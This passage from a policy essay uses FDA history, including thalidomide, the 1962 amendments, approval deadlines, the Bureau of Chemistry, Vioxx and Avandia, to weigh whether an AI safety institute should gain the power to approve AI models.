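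In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell Kevadon, its brand of the sedative thalidomide. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer trained as a pharmacologist and a physician. Merrell put intense pressure on her and her superiors. Kelsey kept refusing to approve the drug because the company had submitted little clinical evidence and too little information about the effects of long-term use. Each time she ruled the application incomplete, the 60-day review period started again.

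By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns. Thousands of children worldwide were born with these defects. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge.

Kelsey was worried about poor evidence and about signs of nerve damage in long-term users of the drug. She had not predicted birth defects, but the standard of proof she held to kept that danger out, which was a technical achievement. It was also a performative and moral success, because the public saw a doctor who had said no to a drug company and had been right.

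Congress acted quickly. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices and advertising. After thalidomide became big news he reintroduced his legislation with provisions that the FDA had drafted. Both houses passed it unanimously in October 1962, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). The price controls did not survive. The amendments changed the FDA's position in several ways:

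- A company now needed the FDA's positive approval, so the agency's silence no longer counted as permission.
- The company had to prove that its drug worked, using adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts.
- The FDA would watch clinical trials more closely, and with some exceptions the people in them had to give informed consent.
- Manufacturers had to report serious side effects after a drug went on sale, and to accept regular inspections of their factories.

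The FDA also had to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. It hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose thirty panels of six experts examined about 3,400 formulations between 1966 and 1969. After years of hearings and lawsuits, the agency concluded that about a third of the drugs did not work. Companies were bound to fight such decisions, and the academy's scientists gave the FDA technical authority it could not yet have claimed alone.

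These accounts come from the FDA's own anniversary publications, which present the agency favorably. But one of these publications also describes a drawback of the 1962 law, which raised people's expectations of the FDA. When a safety problem shook their confidence, they could react quickly and dramatically.

### Power over the tests

The FDA has most of its influence before it makes a decision. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The testing and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. Because a company needs certain results to get approval, the regulator can tell it how to run the tests. The regulator's standard is usually higher than the company's own, so the company tests more than it otherwise would.

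Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company wants to be on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. G. Kirk Raab, who became president of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1985, used to compare the FDA to a Brazilian soldier who had once kept him off an airstrip at gunpoint, according to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's critical review of Carpenter's book.

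Over time the FDA's requirements became the normal way to develop a drug. Companies first test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy people, and then run two more phases to test safety and effectiveness in patients. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute did much to shape the FDA's ideas about phased trials, but an agency with less scientific standing would have found it harder to turn those ideas into rules.

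The FDA has less leverage over a company once the company's drug is on sale, because the company already has the approval it wanted. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises, or 31%.

Fines give a regulator less power over companies than the authority to approve products does. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts drug companies, which cannot enter the market without approval, with large technology companies, which can budget for fines each year. Requiring approval would probably do more than fines to make AI companies run better tests, if the government knew which tests to ask for.

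### When should an agency approve a product?

Suppose that an agency must decide about a product that might turn out to be harmful. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, B the benefit to the public if it is safe, and L the loss if it is harmful. Approval brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected loss of pL. Refusal brings neither. The agency should therefore approve when

(1 − p)B > pL,

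which rearranges to

p < B / (B + L).

If B = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the agency should approve any product with less than a 10% chance of being harmful.

Now suppose that officials fear a scandal and act as if the loss were 19. The threshold falls to 1/20, or 5%. Take 100 products that each have a 7% chance of being harmful. If the agency approved them all, the public could expect 93 units of benefit from the safe ones and 63 units of loss from the seven harmful ones, a net gain of 30. The agency refuses all 100 because, by its own figures, the seven harmful products would cause a loss of 133, which is more than the benefit of 93.

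The extra caution sometimes serves the public, because a scandal may lead people to distrust good medicines as well as the bad one, and that harm should be counted. But if the officials are only protecting themselves and the agency, their extra caution harms the public.

FDA officials have reason to fear approving a harmful drug, because people notice wrongful approvals much more than wrongful delays. When a drug injures a patient, the prescription links the patient to the drug, the public record shows that the FDA approved it, and the patient may have a lawyer. If a patient dies because a good drug came a year late, the death is recorded as a death from the disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed.

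Insiders and reporters add to the difference. The journalist Morton Mintz recalled in Nieman Reports that after he broke the story of Kelsey and thalidomide, FDA whistleblowers began bringing him cases in which the agency's leaders were rushing to approve drugs on poor evidence. According to an FDA oral history, John Nestor and other FDA reviewers complained at a congressional hearing in August 1974 of pressure to approve drugs that they thought ineffective or unsafe. Alexander Schmidt, the commissioner at the time, said he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the FDA for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings about approvals were too frequent to count.

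Delay becomes visible when the people who suffer from it organize, as AIDS patients did. Congress has also held the kind of hearing that Schmidt could not find. At one, covered in The Pink Sheet's *Hill Hearing Casts Spotlight On FDA Drug Approval Process*, the FDA's Janet Woodcock had to defend the agency against criticism that its reviews were too slow.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1974 that the 1962 amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by about 60% and delayed others by two years or more, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*. The loss to patients was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because new drugs also became rarer in some other countries in those years, and about a third of the drugs the FDA had approved under the old law turned out not to work.

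The simple rule also leaves out the choice that regulators make most often, which is to wait for more evidence. Carpenter built his 2004 model around it. The agency watches harm build up during a series of trials according to

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where X(t) is the harm it has observed by time t, μ is the true danger of the product, z(t) is random noise and σ sets how strong the noise is. The longer the agency watches, the better it can tell danger from bad luck, though each further month teaches it less. Carpenter assumes that an agency cannot reverse an approval without cost to its reputation. It therefore keeps waiting for a while after the simple rule would tell it to approve.

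Waiting for more evidence can be worth much more than approving a product now. Suppose a product has an 8% chance of being harmful, with B = 1 and L = 9 as before. Approving it now is worth 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20. If one more study would settle whether it is harmful, and the delay would use up a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth 0.92 × 0.9, or about 0.83. Immediate approval would be the better choice only if the delay used up more than three-quarters of the benefit.

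In practice, studies seldom settle a question completely, and some products lose their value quickly. A drug may stay useful for decades, but a long review could take up much of an AI model's useful life.

### What happened when the FDA had deadlines

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to targets for finishing its reviews. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Delay became a visible error because anyone could count the missed targets.

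Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that after 1992 the FDA's approvals bunched together just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the most serious kind that a drug label can carry. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

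The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter agreed in part, and published a correction, his raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch", as KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported. The corrected figures covered 1993 to 2005:

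| | Drugs approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs (corrected) | 88 | 226 |
| Serious safety problem, original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Serious safety problem, corrected figures | 15% | 5% |

The original percentages imply an odds ratio of about 5.3, and the corrected ones about 3.4. The link remains after the correction, but it rests on few cases. Fifteen per cent of 88 drugs is about 13, and 5% of 226 is about 11, so a handful of missing warnings could change the result noticeably.

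The comparison also doesn't prove that haste caused the problems. Reviewers take longer over drugs with doubtful evidence, so those drugs would reach the deadline more often even if nobody hurried. The bunching is stronger evidence that the deadlines changed what reviewers did, because it appeared only after the deadlines did. It also fits Carpenter's theory, since the FDA was slow when people mainly noticed bad approvals and sped up when Congress and the companies began to count late ones. An AI safety institute with a legal deadline for approving each model would face similar pressure, and it would have only weeks of test results to work from, compared with the FDA's years of trials.

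### Capture or reputation?

Many economists explain regulators' behaviour with capture theory, which holds that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. George Stigler, the theory's best-known advocate, argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and use it to keep out competitors. He advised researchers to ignore a law's stated purpose and look at who gains from it.

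Large drug companies do gain from FDA regulation, so by Stigler's test they had captured the agency. The economist Mary Olson found that the FDA approved drugs faster for companies with more employees and more applications, and Congress's General Accounting Office found in 1995 that companies with more submissions had shorter reviews. Another study found that the 1962 amendments reduced innovation more at small companies than at large ones.

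Carpenter replied in *Protection without Capture* that an honest agency would produce the same pattern. He modelled a regulator that cared about organized patients and consumers' safety, and assumed that companies had no political influence. Large, old companies still did better. The regulator knew them from earlier applications, so it had less to learn about them and decided sooner, even when a familiar company had a below-average safety record. Large companies also tended to be first with a drug for a given disease, when patients were pressing hardest for a treatment. And a delay that could ruin a start-up did a large company little harm relative to its size.

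The model shows that favourable treatment of large companies does not prove capture. It can't show that capture is absent, because Carpenter assumed there was none to see what advantages large companies would still have, and he accepted that political influence could add to them. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* discusses a later book in which he and the historian David Moss complained that people usually allege capture without rigorous proof. Carpenter wanted accusers to show what the public interest required, that policy had shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry had acted to cause the shift.

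The FDA's approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, comes close to meeting that standard. The agency approved the drug in 2021 although its outside advisers had voted heavily that the evidence was too weak. Congressional investigators later found that FDA staff had helped the manufacturer, Biogen, revise its trials, and that the agency then chose a faster route to approval despite questionable data and opposition from some of its own units. Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Interactions with Industry Under Scrutiny* adds that Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. But patients' groups had also pressed hard for approval, and an agency worried about seeming heartless might have made the same choice.

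*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a survey of the research, finds that the FDA mostly follows its advisers' votes and is usually more cautious than they are when it departs from them. An agency captured by drug companies would more often overrule its advisers in the companies' favour. Fear for its reputation seems to explain the FDA's usual decisions better than capture does, though Aduhelm is a serious exception.

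The dispute would soon arise if an AI institute started to approve models. Its staff would know OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind well from years of testing their models, and would probably clear them faster than a newcomer's. Critics would call that capture, and approval times alone could not show whether they were right.

### Whose name is on the mistake?

Concern for reputation also affects when an agency speaks in public. In a 2013 article, the political scientist Moshe Maor, with Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom, examined how Israel's banking regulator responded to opinions about it in the press. The regulator tended to stay silent on subjects where its reputation was already strong, and to respond on central parts of its work where its reputation was still forming. Silence can therefore be a sign of confidence as well as of concealment. One banking regulator is a narrow basis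 for a general rule, but Maor had also compared public warnings about medicines in ten markets, and there too he treated a warning as a decision that could help or hurt the regulator.

An agency risks more by issuing such a warning if it approved the product. A regulator that warns about a drug shows that it is watching, but it also reminds people that it let the drug onto the market. AISI has never approved a model. If it warned of a serious danger in one already on sale, it would risk annoying the company and perhaps a minister, but it would not have to admit a mistake, as it would if it had approved the model.

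The power to approve models would also change what happens when AISI makes an error in testing. Suppose AISI reports that a model gives little help to people planning cyber-attacks, and a new technique then shows that it gives a lot. At present AISI can correct the report, and most of the blame falls on the company that chose to release the model. If AISI had approved the release, ministers, courts and newspapers would ask who had signed the approval, and staff would remember that when they tested the next model.

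The power to approve could also make an agency's risk estimates less accurate. An adviser who thinks there is a 7% chance of serious harm can write 7% and leave ministers to decide whether that is too high. Suppose a gatekeeper also believes the risk is 7% but privately refuses anything above 5%, when a 10% threshold would serve the public better. The gatekeeper has to justify the refusal, and the easiest way is to estimate the risk at 12%. Outsiders can dispute a threshold that an agency states openly, but they would find it much harder to detect caution built into the estimate. Other institutes and companies that relied on the figure would be misled about the model's risk.

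Clear standards would reduce that danger, but the United States has recently acted without them. After the shutdown of June 2026, and a delay to OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 that the White House reportedly requested, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato is hostile to government vetting of AI in general, but its complaint about procedure was reasonable. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval regulation for frontier AI, lists several steps governments should take before adopting it. Kelsey could tell Merrell which evidence was missing, and the law entitled her to ask for it, but an AI tester who refused to approve a model today would have no comparable standard to cite.

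## What happened when a research bureau was told to enforce the law?

The FDA grew out of the Bureau of Chemistry, a laboratory in the US Department of Agriculture that studied food and published its findings. In 1906 Congress told the bureau to help catch companies that broke a new food and drug law. It did both research and enforcement for the next 21 years, until the department split it in two. The bureau is probably the closest precedent for turning an AI safety institute into a regulator, because it got the enforcement job largely for its technical skill.

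### The feeding trials

Harvey Wiley, a chemist with a medical degree, had run the department's chemistry work since 1883. Food companies were using new preservatives, and nobody had properly measured their effects on people who ate them every day. In 1902 Wiley received $5,000 to study this, according to FDA's *Harvey Washington Wiley*. He recruited healthy young men from the civil service, served them government meals and dosed them with preservatives. Newspapers called them the Poison Squad.

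Wiley (1908), in *Influence of Preservatives and Other Substances Added to Foods upon Health*, described the method. Each man promised to eat and drink only what the bureau gave him, and to keep regular hours of work, sleep and exercise. Each trial then had three stages:

1. In the "fore period", the man ate a normal diet until his weight held steady.
2. In the "preservative period", which lasted 20 to 60 days, he ate the same diet with measured doses of the preservative.
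3. In the "after period", he went back to the normal diet so that the chemists could see whether he recovered.

The chemists measured what the men ate and excreted throughout, partly to catch anyone who cheated. About 60 men took part over five years, and Wiley found only three who had broken their promise. His results for boric acid, and for equivalent amounts of borax, were these:

| Daily dose | What Wiley reported |
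|---|---|
| 0.5 g | Little effect at first, but too much to take regularly |
| 1 to 2 g | Milder forms of the symptoms below in many men, though influenza might explain some of them |
| 3 g | Most men could keep working, but they commonly felt ill effects |
| 4 to 5 g | Most men lost their appetite and could not work |

He also reported some results that did not help his campaign. Salicylic acid was less harmful than most scientists believed, and saltpetre had very little effect. He still advised against using any of the seven kinds of substance he tested.

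The trials had serious weaknesses. Distillations' *Harvey Wiley's Fierce Pursuit of Food Safety* (2019) describes how the men discovered that the borax was in the butter and milk and began to avoid both. Wiley then switched to capsules. Half the men dropped out because of illness before the fifth round of the borax trial, and only three of twelve finished the sodium benzoate trial. The men probably knew when they were taking a preservative, and people who expect to feel ill often report headaches and nausea, which were among the main symptoms.

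Accounts differ on whether the borax trial had a comparison group. Distillations describes two groups that took turns receiving the preservative, while American Heritage describes six men on boric acid and six on borax at the same time. Under the second design, an influenza outbreak during the preservative period could easily have looked like an effect of the preservative.

The public cared little about these flaws, and the trials made Wiley famous. In *Law and Politics at the Bureau of Chemistry*, the legal historian Dan Ernst (2025) describes the coalition Wiley built for a food law. It included state chemists, doctors, women's groups, journalists and large food processors, who expected the law to hurt rivals that sold cheap adulterated food. Coppin and High are harsher in *The Politics of Purity*, arguing that Wiley was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain and wanted the law to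 enlarge his bureau. On either account, the bureau had allies and opponents in industry before it had any power over companies. It was also not fully independent. When an agriculture secretary suppressed his reports, Wiley presented the findings in public lectures.

### The bureau gets a law to enforce

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs. The bureau's chemists examined samples. If they found a violation, the company could answer at a hearing, and the Secretary of Agriculture then decided whether to send the case to a federal prosecutor. The maximum fine for a first offence was $200 (Hayes and Ruff, *The Administration of the Federal Food and Drugs Act*).

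Enforcement increased the bureau's appropriation, which rose from $155,000 in 1906 to $963,780 in 1912. Hayes and Ruff put the funds specifically for enforcing the Act at $625,000 in 1912, or roughly two-thirds of the total, so enforcement had become the bureau's main business within six years.

The Act banned added ingredients in food that might harm health, but it did not list them or set safe amounts. According to Distillations, an industry association had persuaded Congress to remove a clause requiring the department to set standards. In practice, officials determined what the law meant when they decided which preservatives were harmful. Wiley's opinion of benzoate, which a ketchup maker could ignore before 1906, could now lead to a prosecution.

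Wiley's 1908 paper shows how the two jobs became mixed. Manufacturers said that the small amounts they used were safe. His trials could not rule this out, so he offered what he called a mathematical demonstration that they were wrong. Let h(d) be the harm from a daily dose d. Harm is zero when the dose is zero, and it reaches its maximum at the lethal dose. Wiley drew a smooth curve between these points and concluded that

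h(d) > 0 for every d > 0.

But he had assumed this when he drew the curve. Suppose instead that the body can safely dispose of any amount up to some threshold t. Then

h(d) = 0 for d ≤ t, and h(d) > 0 for d > t.

This also gives no harm at zero and death at the lethal dose. Only trials at low doses could tell the two curves apart.

Wiley then gave a different reason for a total ban. If the law allowed small quantities, he wrote, experts would never agree on how small, and endless litigation would follow. That is a good argument for a simple rule, but it isn't evidence about whether a little benzoate makes people ill. His own trial of saltpetre had found little harm, yet he thought its danger in large doses should deter anyone responsible for public health from saying anything favourable about its use. His reasoning was much like that of the gatekeeper who puts extra caution into a risk estimate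 instead of stating it openly.

The Supreme Court rejected Wiley's approach in a 1914 case about bleached flour. It held that the government had to show that the food might injure someone's health, not just that it contained a substance that was poisonous in larger amounts.

### Two boards to control one chemist

Companies soon took their complaints to Wiley's superior, James Wilson, the Secretary of Agriculture. Fruit growers wanted to keep using sulphur dioxide, canners wanted to use saccharin, and millers wanted to bleach their flour. Wilson asked Wiley to relent, and Wiley refused.

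In April 1907 Wilson created a Board of Food and Drug Inspection to consider the bureau's cases. Wiley chaired it, and the other members were George McCabe, the department's chief lawyer, and Frederick Dunlap, a chemist who reported directly to Wilson. Ernst found that the board was unanimous in about a third of its cases, and that McCabe and Dunlap outvoted Wiley in the rest. McCabe thought some prosecutions lacked evidence, some concerned trivial offences, and others fell outside the Act. When someone objected that the Act didn't cover a case, Wiley replied, "We must read it into the law."

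Some manufacturers went to President Theodore Roosevelt, who called a meeting with Wilson and Wiley. Wiley (1929) recalled in *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law* that he told Roosevelt benzoate was harmful, and Roosevelt struck the table and told the ketchup makers to stop using it. A congressman whose firm canned corn then asked about saccharin. Wiley called it extremely injurious before the president could speak. Roosevelt replied that his doctor gave it to him every day, and that anyone who called it injurious was an idiot.

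Roosevelt then ordered a second board to review the science. In January 1908 he wrote that it would have five members, all "eminent medical men or physiological chemists", according to Scientific American's *The United States Referee Board*. Its chairman was Ira Remsen, the president of Johns Hopkins University. Remsen had an awkward connection to the subject, because a chemist in his laboratory had discovered saccharin while working on a problem he suggested. The encyclopedia entry *Remsen, Ira* says that he nevertheless acted impartially, and the Referee Board's conclusions support this:

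| | Roosevelt at the meeting | Wiley | Referee Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzoate | Harmful | Harmful in any amount | Harmless in small amounts |
| Saccharin | Harmless | Extremely harmful | Possibly harmful above about 0.3 g, and a fraud on buyers who expected sugar |

The board contradicted the president on benzoate and only partly agreed with him on saccharin. It also seems to have judged benzoate better than Wiley did, since US rules still allow small amounts in food. The rules do not allow borax, which Wiley also condemned.

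Wilson's motives were less scientific, and even an honest panel can be useful to a politician who wants to delay a decision. Wilson told saccharin makers that he had set up the Referee Board for "conserving the interests of the manufacturers, by insuring them a sane hearing". He also promised California's fruit growers that he would not seize their sulphured fruit until the department knew more. In 1929 Wiley complained that this indulgence had lasted 22 years.

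The government now had two official scientific opinions on benzoate in ketchup, which gave Wilson a new reason to control what the bureau said. When a manufacturer challenged Indiana's benzoate ban in federal court, the state asked for bureau staff as witnesses. By Wiley's account, Wilson refused because they would be testifying against the Referee Board. Wilson also told the department's editor not to print the bureau's benzoate study, but the editor misunderstood and had it printed. According to Hayes and Ruff, Wiley charged that Wilson then refused to allow a reprint. Secretaries had suppressed reports before 1906, but those reports had not contradicted the department's position in court.

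### Coca-Cola goes to court

In 1909 federal officials seized forty barrels and twenty kegs of Coca-Cola syrup in Tennessee. Wiley thought caffeine harmful and objected to its sale in a drink that children bought. By his account, Secretary Wilson had blocked the case despite the bureau's evidence, and let it go to court only after an Atlanta newspaper owner threatened to publish the story.

Coca-Cola responded by hiring the psychologist Harry Hollingworth, who gave 16 people caffeine or dummy capsules over 40 days and tested their mental and physical performance. In parts of the study, neither the subjects nor the people testing them knew who had taken caffeine. The Poison Squad trials had lacked this safeguard against expectations affecting the results. Hollingworth found little sign of harm. He probably would not have run the study if the government had not sued.

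In 1911 the trial judge ruled for the company without deciding whether caffeine was harmful. He reasoned that caffeine was part of the drink's normal recipe, so nobody had "added" it in the sense the Act required. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 1916. The company later settled by paying the costs of the case and cutting the drink's caffeine by half.

By then Wiley had left. In 1910 Wilson had ordered the bureau's chemists to send their findings directly to McCabe, who decided whether each case was strong enough to continue. A year later McCabe tried to remove Wiley for hiring an outside chemist in a way that appeared to evade a limit on experts' pay. One of Wiley's allies in Congress called a hearing, supporters sent the White House a great many letters, and President Taft kept him. Wiley's reputation made him very hard to dismiss, as Carpenter's theory would predict, but it did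 not restore his authority over cases. He resigned in 1912 and went to *Good Housekeeping*, which paid him twice as much.

### Why the department split the bureau

The bureau was calmer after Wiley. The department abolished the Board of Food and Drug Inspection in 1915, and officials usually warned a company about an isolated violation before prosecuting it. But the department still decided to separate research from enforcement in 1927, fifteen years after Wiley's departure. Its officials gave several reasons:

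- **Speed.** The bureau chief's 1927 report, which Hayes and Ruff quote, explained that delay harms business, so a regulatory chemist has to decide quickly and will sometimes be wrong. A research chemist has to keep checking.
- **Relations with industry.** The same report noted that a regulator concentrates on the few products that break the law, while a researcher mostly helps the companies whose products comply with it.
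- **Competition for resources.** Walter Campbell, who ran the regulatory work, wrote that when money or staff ran short, "it was usually the research work that gave way".

William Jardine, by then Secretary of Agriculture, told Congress that research and regulation mixed no better than water and oil.

Campbell's explanation does not fit the bureau's last years very well. Charles Browne, a sugar chemist, was its chief from 1924 to 1927, and FDA's *Charles A. Browne* says research flourished under him while enforcement lagged. According to Wiley, Browne had made clear before taking the job that he did not want an active part in enforcement. So either research or enforcement could suffer, depending partly on what interested the chief.

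Jardine also had administrative reasons. He wanted to revitalize the Bureau of Soils by merging it with the chemists, and he had to appoint some new heads anyway, so he could reorganize without demoting anyone. Congress approved the split in an annual spending law. Wiley complained that Congress had held no hearings on the change, which he called a murder. His more serious objection was that food chemists needed direct contact with the problems inspectors found, or they would not know what to study.

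The split separated long-term research from regulation but preserved some of that contact. The regulators, whose organization became the Food and Drug Administration in 1930, kept their own technical staff and testing laboratories. USDA's *Chemistry in the United States Department of Agriculture* (1927) shows that the new research bureau checked the quality of the regulators' chemicals and measured vitamins in foods and drugs to guide enforcement.

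Separation did not protect the regulators from politicians, because they still worked for the Secretary of Agriculture. In 1930 the FDA's chief opposed a bill that would have let manufacturers put corn sugar in jam without saying so on the label. The bill never left committee, but that December the secretary announced that manufacturers did not have to declare corn sugar in any food that normally contained sugar. A few years later, Time reported that FDA staff spent a third of their time checking that growers had washed off insecticides, which other parts of the department were handing out.

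### How much of the trouble came from combining the jobs?

Wiley's personality explains part of what happened. A more tactful chief might have kept Roosevelt's support, and one who cared more about legal limits might have lost fewer votes to McCabe. Wiley already opposed most additives before he had the power to prosecute, so enforcement did not create his bias.

Much of the trouble in court came from the weak statute. The Act named no preservatives and set no safe amounts, so a separate regulator would also have struggled to say which ones were illegal, and would have faced the same argument about whether Coca-Cola had "added" caffeine.

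But combining research and enforcement also did damage. Companies had a strong reason to attack the bureau's science, since discrediting a study could now stop a prosecution, and the secretary had a reason to silence chemists whose findings weakened the department's legal position. Research and enforcement also had to compete for the same staff, and that competition continued long after Wiley left. A clearer law would have reduced disputes about science, but companies would still have fought over the evidence, and a more polite chief would still have had to divide one budget between research and enforcement.

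The most useful warning for an AI safety institute may be that Congress gave the bureau enforcement work before anyone had agreed on standards for preservatives. As a result, the bureau's scientists had to defend their findings and a legal threshold at the same time.

### Did enforcement make the science more useful?

There is a good case that enforcing the law pushed the bureau towards more practical research, because companies would contest its answers. Ketchup makers said they could not manage without benzoate, so the Bureau of Chemistry experimented with making ketchup without preservatives and studied how opened and unopened bottles spoiled. Burton Howard, who led its microscopy laboratory, developed a way to measure mould in ketchup, and the government relied on it in court to prove that manufacturers had used rotten tomatoes. A laboratory that only published general studies of food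 might not have done either piece of work.

Enforcement also gave the chemists more evidence, because inspectors collected samples from across the country and sent them to the bureau's laboratories. The 1906 Act gave inspectors no right to enter factories, but many manufacturers let them in anyway. This is some evidence that an agency can keep voluntary access after it becomes an enforcer, at least when fines are small and most companies have little to hide. FDA credits the inspection programme with transforming the American food supply within a decade. That is the agency's own view of its origins, and canning methods were improving at the same time, but inspection let the bureau act on bad batches rather than only publish reports about them.

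The bureau's best applied work came from working on real cases, which a research body can do without deciding whom to prosecute. Wiley's paper on preservatives went wrong when he also tried to decide what the law should allow. So an institute could get much of the benefit by testing products for a regulator, if the regulator shared its cases and acted on the results.

### Vioxx and the office that could only advise

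The later FDA shows what can happen when a regulator does not act on its scientists' results. By 2004, its Office of Drug Safety was studying the side effects of drugs already on sale, but it could not order a warning or a withdrawal. It advised the Office of New Drugs, which had approved those drugs.

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. In 2000, a large trial found that patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not simply order a new label, so it negotiated with Merck, and the label did not mention the heart risk until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found that patients on the drug had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on a placebo. About 20 million Americans had used Vioxx.

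David Graham, a scientist in the Office of Drug Safety, testified to the Senate Finance Committee that November. He had studied the records of 1.4 million patients of the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente and found that high doses of Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease. Extrapolating from studies to the whole country, he estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, though the true number could be quite different. He also told the senators that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that officials who had approved a drug were reluctant to believe it was dangerous. Another FDA official defended the agency's handling of Vioxx at the same hearing.

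Two reviews in 2006 supported much of Graham's complaint about the organization. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had no clear process for deciding what to do about drugs already on sale. The safety office's role was unclear, and managers did not systematically track its recommendations. The safety office had 106 staff in 2005, while the Office of New Drugs had 715. The safety office and its predecessors had had eight directors in ten years.

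The FDA's funding made this imbalance worse. From 1980 to 2006, the number of staff paid from the agency's ordinary budget grew by less than 1%, while the number paid from other sources, mostly company fees, increased almost fourfold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration* (2008). Until 2002, the law largely reserved drug companies' fees for reviewing new products, so the safety office gained little from them.

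The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, published its review in September 2006. It recommended that the safety office and the Office of New Drugs share authority over safety decisions after approval, and that safety staff join the teams reviewing new drugs. Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd had proposed a separate centre for drug safety, with its own power to act. The institute's plan kept the two groups together because what reviewers learn before approval helps them interpret side effects afterwards, and vice versa.

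Congress gave the FDA as a whole more power in 2007. The agency could order companies to study drugs already on sale, require changes to safety labels, demand plans for controlling a drug's risks, and fine companies that did not comply. Congress also told it to build a system by 2012 for detecting side effects in the medical records of 100 million patients. The new powers directly addressed the problem of long negotiations like the one over Vioxx's label. They did less to change the safety office's position inside the agency. The FDA had to consult both offices before demanding a risk-control plan, but the safety office still could not act alone.

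A dispute over the diabetes drug Avandia soon tested the new arrangement. In 2010 the head of the safety office recommended taking the drug off the market because it might cause heart attacks. The head of the Office of New Drugs wanted to keep it on sale with stronger warnings. Janet Woodcock, who oversaw both offices, restricted its use under the 2007 powers. In 2013, after outside experts re-examined a key trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks, the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. If the safety office could have acted alone in 2010, it would probably have withdrawn the drug on evidence that later looked much weaker.

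## What happens to expertise when an agency is given more tasks?

Research at the Bureau of Chemistry gave way whenever money or staff ran short, according to the man who ran its regulatory work. Many other agencies with several jobs have had the same trouble. People often call it mission creep, which means that an agency's work spreads beyond the task it was built for. But they use the term for three different things:

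- **Legislators add tasks.** Congress gave the Bureau of Chemistry a food law to enforce in 1906. It also gives some duties to every federal agency at once. The law professor Eric Biber, in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), lists considering the environment, reducing paperwork, answering requests for information and sparing small businesses.
- **The agency seeks tasks.** After 1938, FDA officials began to ask for evidence that some new drugs worked, although the law required only evidence of safety.
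- **Effort shifts between tasks the agency already has.** Nobody changes the law or asks for new work, but staff spend more of their time on one job and less on another.

A legislature can limit an agency's tasks by assigning no new ones and by writing a narrow statute to stop the agency from seeking more. Shifts in the agency's effort are harder to prevent, or even notice, because its official duties stay the same.

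### Do agencies want more work?

The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to maximize their budgets, since a bigger budget brings them more pay, power and prestige. They also know better than legislators what their work costs, so they can persuade legislators to buy too much of it. If Niskanen was right, AISI's managers should welcome the job of approving or rejecting AI models, because it would need hundreds of new staff.

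The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that officials often care more about autonomy than about growth. They want a clear task that they know how to do, with few rivals and few critics. Over time an agency develops a culture, by which Wilson meant a shared view of its central task and how to do it. Staff tend to resist tasks that don't fit this culture. If they have to accept one, they put less energy into it than into the work they respect. If the agency hires new people for the task, it may end up with two conflicting cultures.

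Wilson's best-known example is the FBI. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran it for almost half a century, kept it out of drug investigations, although they would have brought him more agents and a larger budget. He feared that undercover drug work would corrupt his staff. The FBI got joint responsibility for enforcing federal drug law only in 1982, about ten years after his death.

Niskanen's theory has trouble explaining Hoover's behavior, while Wilson's can explain both Hoover and the FDA officials who asked whether drugs worked. Judging a drug's effects was close to what the FDA's doctors and chemists already did. But Wilson's theory is hard to test, because an observer can usually decide afterwards that a neglected task must have been foreign to the agency's existing work.

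The AI institutes look more like Wilson's agencies so far, since AISI's staff do not want to impose requirements on developers. Parliament could still give them that job. In that case, Wilson's theory suggests that the scientists would neglect enforcement, but the Bureau of Chemistry often neglected research instead. Knowing what an agency's staff and leaders are rewarded for helps predict which job they will neglect.

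### A model of two tasks

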